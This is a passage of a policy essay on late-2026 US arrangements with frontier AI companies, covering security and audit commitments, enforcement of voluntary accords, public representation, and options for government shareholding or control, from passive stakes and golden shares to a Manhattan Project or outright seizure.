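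The published conditions cover cybersecurity but not the audits that companies promised in the accord. A company could therefore neglect its audits and still keep its place in the export programme. The government could combine the two arrangements by giving priority only to developers whose outside auditors had found their controls adequate. That would give companies a commercial reason to keep their promises, although the government would first have to decide which auditors to trust.

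Companies have also helped the government with research. In October, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, the government's AI programme for science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about a third of 1% of what the largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. If the companies valued the credits at list prices, the contribution cost them even less. The tools and credits could still make a large difference to scientists. The Atlantic Council cites a Stanford finding that academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

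A year after the essay appeared, the two sides had put parts of the grand bargain into practice, but separately:

| What Buchanan and Collins wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Faster approval for power projects | Federal efforts to speed up permits, unfinished reform of grid connections |
| Visas for foreign researchers | New fees, one of which courts have blocked |
| Help against foreign spies | A promise in the Action Plan, but no common standard for protecting weights |
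| Help with military use of AI | Seven companies supplying classified systems, with Anthropic shut out |
| More safety testing | Agreements between CAISI and five developers, plus a voluntary review before release |

The companies have done more of what Buchanan and Collins asked than the government has, which makes it harder to argue that industry's reluctance is the main obstacle to closer ties. This doesn't prove that the companies are more public-spirited than the government, since military contracts bring in money and testing may help them avoid regulation.

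### Who moves first

The company and the state would each prefer the other to go first. Once a company has its permits and has finished its data centre, it has less reason to keep paying for expensive security, but if it pays for the security first, the permits may never come.

Some simple mathematics shows when a promise is likely to hold. Suppose a company would gain *g* by breaking the deal today, but would otherwise receive a benefit *b* in every later year that the deal survives. If the chance of the deal surviving from one year to the next is *p*, the company can expect future benefits of

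bp + bp² + bp³ + … = bp / (1 − p).

Ignoring interest, a company gains by keeping its promise only if the expected future benefits of the deal exceed the gain from cheating. For example, a company might receive $1 billion a year from the deal and be able to gain $3 billion by cheating. If the deal has an 80% chance of surviving each year, the future benefits are worth $4 billion, so the company keeps its word. If the chance is 70%, they are worth $2.3 billion, so it cheats. A company that expects the government to abandon the deal soon therefore has a reason to abandon it first.

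The two sides can lower the gain from cheating by exchanging less at a time. The government could approve one gigawatt, check the company's security and then approve the next, much as it paid the railway builders in stages. This suits a project that grows over several years, but not a warning about a foreign hacking operation, which is useful only if the government passes it on immediately.

### Enforcement and elections

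Nobody can directly enforce the accord. A company that announces controls it doesn't have might face claims that it misled its customers or investors, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who could bring such claims. The government could also punish a company informally by withholding contracts or export licences. This could be effective, but officials could do the same to a company that kept its promises but annoyed them in some other way.

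A contract would be stronger, because a court can interpret its terms and award damages. But it would have to define good security precisely enough for a judge to recognise it, and AI companies may need to change their defences every few months. The contract could name an independent body to update the standard, so that neither side could change it alone.

Elections can undo even promises that Congress writes into law. Buchanan and Collins describe how a law subsidising clean energy helped the United States add more than 100 gigawatts of capacity under Biden, and how Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" then gutted key parts of the effort in July 2025. A company planning a power plant has to look much further ahead than the next election. The accord is even more fragile, because nothing in it binds whoever becomes president in January 2029. The Atlantic Council commission wants a strategy that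 lasts beyond one administration. It had two Republicans and two Democrats from Congress as honorary co-chairs, but their support doesn't commit either party.

Supporters of voluntary arrangements reply that fixed terms would soon be out of date. CNAS, which wants some mandatory disclosure, also doubts that rigid rules would work while the technology is changing so quickly. The companies signed the accord and received its first deadlines within about ten weeks, and Congress would probably have taken far longer to pass a law. Pledges can also lead to firmer arrangements. Buchanan and Collins say that voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, together with CAISI's work, led companies to promise independent safety tests. Some companies later gave CAISI access to models before release.

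That is fair evidence that companies keep some voluntary promises, but testing with CAISI was an easy one to keep because it required little of them and gave them expert advice on national security. The accord will be harder to keep when an auditor finds a serious fault just before a profitable release. If the company and a competitor whose model has the same fault both delay their releases, the accord will have achieved something that competition alone probably wouldn't.

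### Who speaks for the public

A bargain between companies and the government can harm people outside it. When a company gets permits for a data centre, the neighbours have to live with the noise and pollution. Elected officials are supposed to represent those neighbours, but they also want the investment.

The membership of the Atlantic Council commission shows how easily industry can dominate the discussion. Twelve of its 19 commissioners worked for technology companies. Five of the 12 were from companies that develop frontier models or run very large clouds (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), two were from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and five were from companies that sell business software, cloud services or networking equipment. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, had one seat, and no commissioner came from a trade union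 or an environmental group.

The Atlantic Council's own experts and contributors wrote the report, and the organisation requires donors to leave it in control of the content. Commissioners from industry also know things about chips and models that outsiders don't. The report calls for clear safeguards and for companies to report incidents, so it isn't just a list of what companies want. But people who pay higher electricity bills or lose work to AI might have put different demands first.

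The commission argues that the United States can't compete without public trust. It cites surveys in which 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79–84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. People who distrust AI can block data centres and vote for politicians who promise to, so a deal that ignores their concerns may not last.

Buchanan and Collins want civil society involved too, and they say companies rather than citizens should pay for new energy projects. They don't explain who would hold the companies to that. Congress could do so by publishing the terms of any bargain, holding hearings and voting on the money and legal powers involved. This would take longer than signing a deal at the White House, but opponents would be heard before construction began instead of having to fight each project afterwards.

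In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate AI policy. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

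## Government shareholding and state control

Governments and AI companies can't easily force each other to keep a bargain. A government that wants a firmer arrangement can own shares in the companies or take over some of their decisions, and it can do either without the other. The US government owns almost a tenth of Intel but has no seat on its board, and it owned no part of Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5.

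| Option | Actual or proposed case | What the state gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive public fund | Intel stake, 2025; OpenAI's proposed fund | A share of the gains |
| Shares with votes | Bernie Sanders's 50% levy | Half the votes, and board seats |
| Golden share | US Steel, 2025 | A veto over certain decisions |
| Soft nationalisation | The Fable 5 order, 2026 | A say over access and release |
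| State-run project | The Manhattan Project | Control of goals, staff and sites |
| Outright seizure | American railways, 1917 | The whole business |

The table runs roughly from least government control to most, but half the votes in a company could easily give the government more control than a golden share with a narrow veto.

### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later the government agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Trump said Tan came in "wanting to keep his job, and he ended up giving us $10 billion" (GBH, 2025).

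The government paid for its Intel stake with grants and other support it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no governance or information rights. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before chip shares fell in the autumn and about $41 billion afterward, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint.

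That is an excellent return for taxpayers, but it doesn't show that the stake made Intel better at producing chips. The credit agency Fitch said the deal gave Intel more cash but did little about weak demand for its products, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Much of the money would have reached Intel as grants anyway, so taking shares in return mainly changed who gains if Intel recovers.

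By October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later), worth around $30 billion. Most were in chips, minerals and quantum computing. None was with a frontier AI developer, though OpenAI had been offering to make such a deal.

### Donated shares

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, proposes a Public Wealth Fund to give every American a stake in AI's growth. According to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*, AI companies would provide part of the starting capital, and the fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses.

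OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate 1–5% of its own shares, so the fund wouldn't need tax money (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). By July 2026, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5%, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

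Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $9 a year. The fund might have to sell shares to pay even that, because OpenAI loses money. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he didn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time" (*Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*).

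This would share the gains but do almost nothing for the American lead, since OpenAI would get no chips, power or researchers in return. It might help indirectly if it made the public friendlier to AI. About 73% of voters oppose data centres in their communities, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in The National, and $9 a year probably won't change many minds. The fund could instead spend its $3.1 billion a year on computing for universities and small companies. That would cover the yearly cost of about half a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which is a lot for academics but very little compared with what the hyperscalers are building.

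OpenAI may also have more self-interested reasons. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the company could be trying to win over the public, befriend Trump or secure government contracts.

In October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, committing 5% of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval, to a Public Benefit Fund that the company itself will own. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board can add up to another 2%. If the value doubled and the board gave the maximum each time, the fund would have about 9%. The money could go to non-profits or directly to particular groups of people, and $200 million is for studying AI's effect on jobs.

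The government gets no shares and no say, so it gains no financial interest in treating Anthropic leniently. But the public has no say either, because the company decides who benefits. The fund isn't meant to affect the American lead and probably won't.

President Trump has shown interest in government shareholding but has not committed to it. In June he said he liked the idea that the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he was discussing voluntary stakes and that his advisers disagreed about where to put them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

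When TIME asked Trump about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the frontier laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more of AI companies and to vote its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he released the text of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or very large models. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to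 give the Treasury half of the company.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public couldn't lose even if AI turned out to be a bubble (AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026)). He is right in the sense that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares. But 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, seven times OpenAI's annual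 revenue, and companies spending heavily on chips don't have that much cash to distribute. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but it would then give up the control that the bill is meant to secure.

The bill would also make it harder for companies to raise money. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, already half-owned by the fund, raises $20 billion from new investors:

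| Owner | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public fund | $500 billion | $510 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $500 billion | $490 billion |
| New investors | – | $20 billion |

The earlier owners lose $10 billion, so the rule works like a 50% tax on raising money by selling shares. This would badly hurt loss-making developers such as OpenAI. Splitting up the technology giants would also stop companies such as Google from funding AI with their advertising profits.

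Sanders might not see slower progress as a flaw, since he says the public must be able to "slow it down". The commission's goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Staying ahead of China isn't among them, although commissioners could use their votes to demand better protection against theft. The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

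### A veto over a few decisions

The US government received a golden share in US Steel when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in 2025. The share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad, without owning an ordinary stake.

A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over a few choices where the company's interest may differ from the country's, such as publishing the weights of its best model or training it in the Gulf. This is the only form of ownership here that could protect the lead directly. It would cost the government little and leave researchers free to choose their methods. But Washington can already block foreign takeovers and restrict exports, so the extra protection might be small. A loosely worded veto would also be dangerous, because officials could threaten to use it to win unrelated concessions.

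### Control in stages

The state can take more control without owning anything. The Cairo Review expects Washington to do this in stages:

1. The government finds out what companies are doing, through model tests and reports on incidents and large computing clusters.
2. It attaches conditions to some releases, checks who may use certain models and restricts the publication of weights.
3. It brings the companies into its own operations, with classified development, secure sites and a say in how they use their computing power.
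4. It takes over a company, if the earlier steps fail or a crisis occurs.

The United States hasn't gone through these stages in order. By late 2026 testing was still mostly voluntary, which puts the country early in the first stage. The Fable 5 order belonged to the second, and the Pentagon's classified agreements had some features of the third.

The Cairo Review describes four kinds of event that could speed up a move toward state control. A developer could judge its own model too dangerous for general release, as happened with Mythos. Officials could learn of a major advance too late. The armed forces could come to depend on frontier models, or China could make a breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization", which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

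Piecemeal control suits a government with specific worries. If officials fear that spies will steal model weights, they can require better security, and if they fear a particular release, they can delay it. Owning the company would add little to either power and would cause disputes over compensation, patents and liability. Those disputes would seem less important to a president who believed that one laboratory was about to build something that could decide a war.

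Gradual state control could help the United States keep its lead if it produced a common security standard. It could also do harm, because companies can't plan around rules that officials invent during each emergency.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and didn't propose a government laboratory. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the programme its highest priority rating for supplies.

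Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would bring the leading AI laboratories into a single project by about 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers at a secure site. He argues that start-ups can't protect very powerful AI systems from Chinese spies, that the systems need a proper chain of command, and that a secure lead would leave time to make them safe.

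A joint project could also pool compute, giving three equal laboratories three times as much together as each has now. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months of progress per doubling, that would add about five months (3.25 × log₂ 3) to the lead, extending it from six and a half months to almost a year. The gain would come only once, because merging companies doesn't increase TSMC's chip production.

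The laboratories would also stop competing to find better methods. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance of making an important discovery in a given year, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.7³). A merged project would have to be more than twice as likely to succeed as any one of them to match that. It might manage this, because its staff could share results and avoid repeating one another's experiments. But if its managers chose the wrong approach, there would be no American rival to show that another worked better.

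Many researchers might be unable or unwilling to work for a nationalised laboratory. A large share come from abroad, and security clearances normally go only to citizens. The government also pays far less than private laboratories. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to compute, and the same could happen in America.

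Government money would make less difference than it did in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and the largest American technology companies together were expected to spend that much every two or three weeks in 2026. Washington could speed up permits for its own project, but it can do that for private companies too. Combining several companies' software, chips and staff would take time, and if this set research back by more than five months, it would cancel out the benefit of pooling compute. A state project would be most useful if investors stopped funding AI, because Congress could keep funding it through a slump.

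Secrecy is a better argument for state control. If a government project didn't sell its models to the public, Chinese developers would have no answers to copy, which could extend the US lead by up to another six and a half months on the Institute for Progress's estimate. But the project would earn nothing from customers, so taxpayers would have to make up the lost revenue. State secrecy can also fail. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. A single AI project would also let Chinese intelligence concentrate on one target instead of several.

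China would probably respond. The Cairo Review says Chinese analysts already see the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as a sign that Washington puts national security above a company's values. It also predicts that Beijing would consider tighter control of its own laboratories if it saw American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold. If China merged three equal laboratories, it would gain the same five months from pooling compute and cancel that part of the American advantage.

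These drawbacks currently make a single project a poor way to extend the lead. That could change if a model became able to do AI research on its own, because secrecy would then matter much more.

### Outright seizure

The United States has seized private industries before. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when they were too congested to supply the war, and the government ran them until March 1920, paying their owners throughout. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to seize them without Congress.

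A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore probably need a new law. The Constitution also requires fair compensation. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth more than $3 trillion in November 2026, over half of what the federal government collects in a year. For that price, the government would get their current models and data centres, but not researchers who chose to resign. Seizure might stop a company from doing something dangerous, but it seems unlikely to keep the country ahead for long.

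### The free-market case

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all these options, from small stakes to full ownership. The institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls them varieties of "AI socialism" or state corporatism. Thierer describes markets as a way of discovering what works, in which many companies try different ideas, customers choose among them, and new companies replace old ones. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses were worthwhile. Thierer thinks this would harm innovation, national competitiveness and free speech.

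The argument from discovery is persuasive against a single national project, because no official in 2020 could have known which laboratories would lead in 2026. It is much less persuasive against a non-voting 5% government stake, which wouldn't require officials to choose any technology.

Thierer's alternatives are broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, and taxes can do much of what a small stake would. If an AI company made $100 billion in taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would take $21 billion, and a 5% shareholder would have a claim on about $4 billion of the rest. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in the same extra $4 billion from that company. The higher rate would also apply to every profitable company, so officials would have no reason to favour one. The main advantage of shares is that they have value now, while loss-making companies such as OpenAI have little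 profit to tax.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about conflicts of interest. It counted federal stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee who "now has a personal stake in the teams", and says that the administration built its portfolio without asking Congress. Governments also find it hard to withdraw after investing. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Quartz that once a state has invested in a company, it tends to give it more support.

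The conflict could become more serious if the government took a stake in Nvidia. Bessent ruled one out in August 2025 because the company didn't need financial help. In late November 2026 Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take one. He had also said he would have loved to, but worried that it could expose the government to charges of insider trading. Trump hadn't raised the idea directly with Nvidia, and it isn't clear how a deal would work, because the company has no large federal grants to convert into shares (Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*).

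Of all the government stakes under discussion, one in Nvidia seems the most likely to damage the American lead. The government's cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China already gave it a financial interest in approving them, and owning shares would add to that interest. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Nvidia already has plenty of money, so a government investment would do little to help it.

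Government ownership might also frighten foreign customers, as Gary Marcus has predicted. A hospital abroad might hesitate to give patient records to a company partly owned by the US government. State ownership doesn't always deter customers. The French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of Airbus, which sells aircraft all over the world. But AI customers may share confidential documents that they wouldn't need to give an aircraft maker, and many countries have kept Huawei out of their telephone networks because they suspect Chinese state influence, regardless of who owns its shares. Foreign customers have most to fear from American legal power, which Washington used against Fable 5 without owning a stake. A small stake would probably add to existing distrust.

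### Whether a passive stake avoids the problem

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) accepts many of these dangers but thinks good rules could contain them. A public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The fund would have few or no votes, and either no board seats or independent directors with a purely financial role. The government would get no special power over what models produce. Companies would still face competition law, liability and open bidding for contracts, and couldn't count on a bailout.

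These rules would answer most of Thierer's concerns about officials directing technology, but would only partly answer Cato's. If the government owned $62.5 billion of OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public about $6 billion, and officials would know this no matter who held the shares. If the government owned equal stakes in all the leading developers, officials would not be tempted to favour one over another, but they would still be tempted to protect them all from regulation and new competitors.

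Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites approvingly, avoids much of this by investing only abroad and owning no more than 10% of any listed company. Norwegian officials therefore don't regulate the companies in its portfolio the way Washington regulates OpenAI.

Written limits on government control may not hold. Intel's filing calls the government a passive shareholder, yet the government acquired its stake after the president had demanded the chief executive's resignation. Kalash's limits would be stronger if Congress wrote them into law, because a president couldn't then remove them alone. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, and DeHaven expects them to look closely at the stakes the administration already owns.
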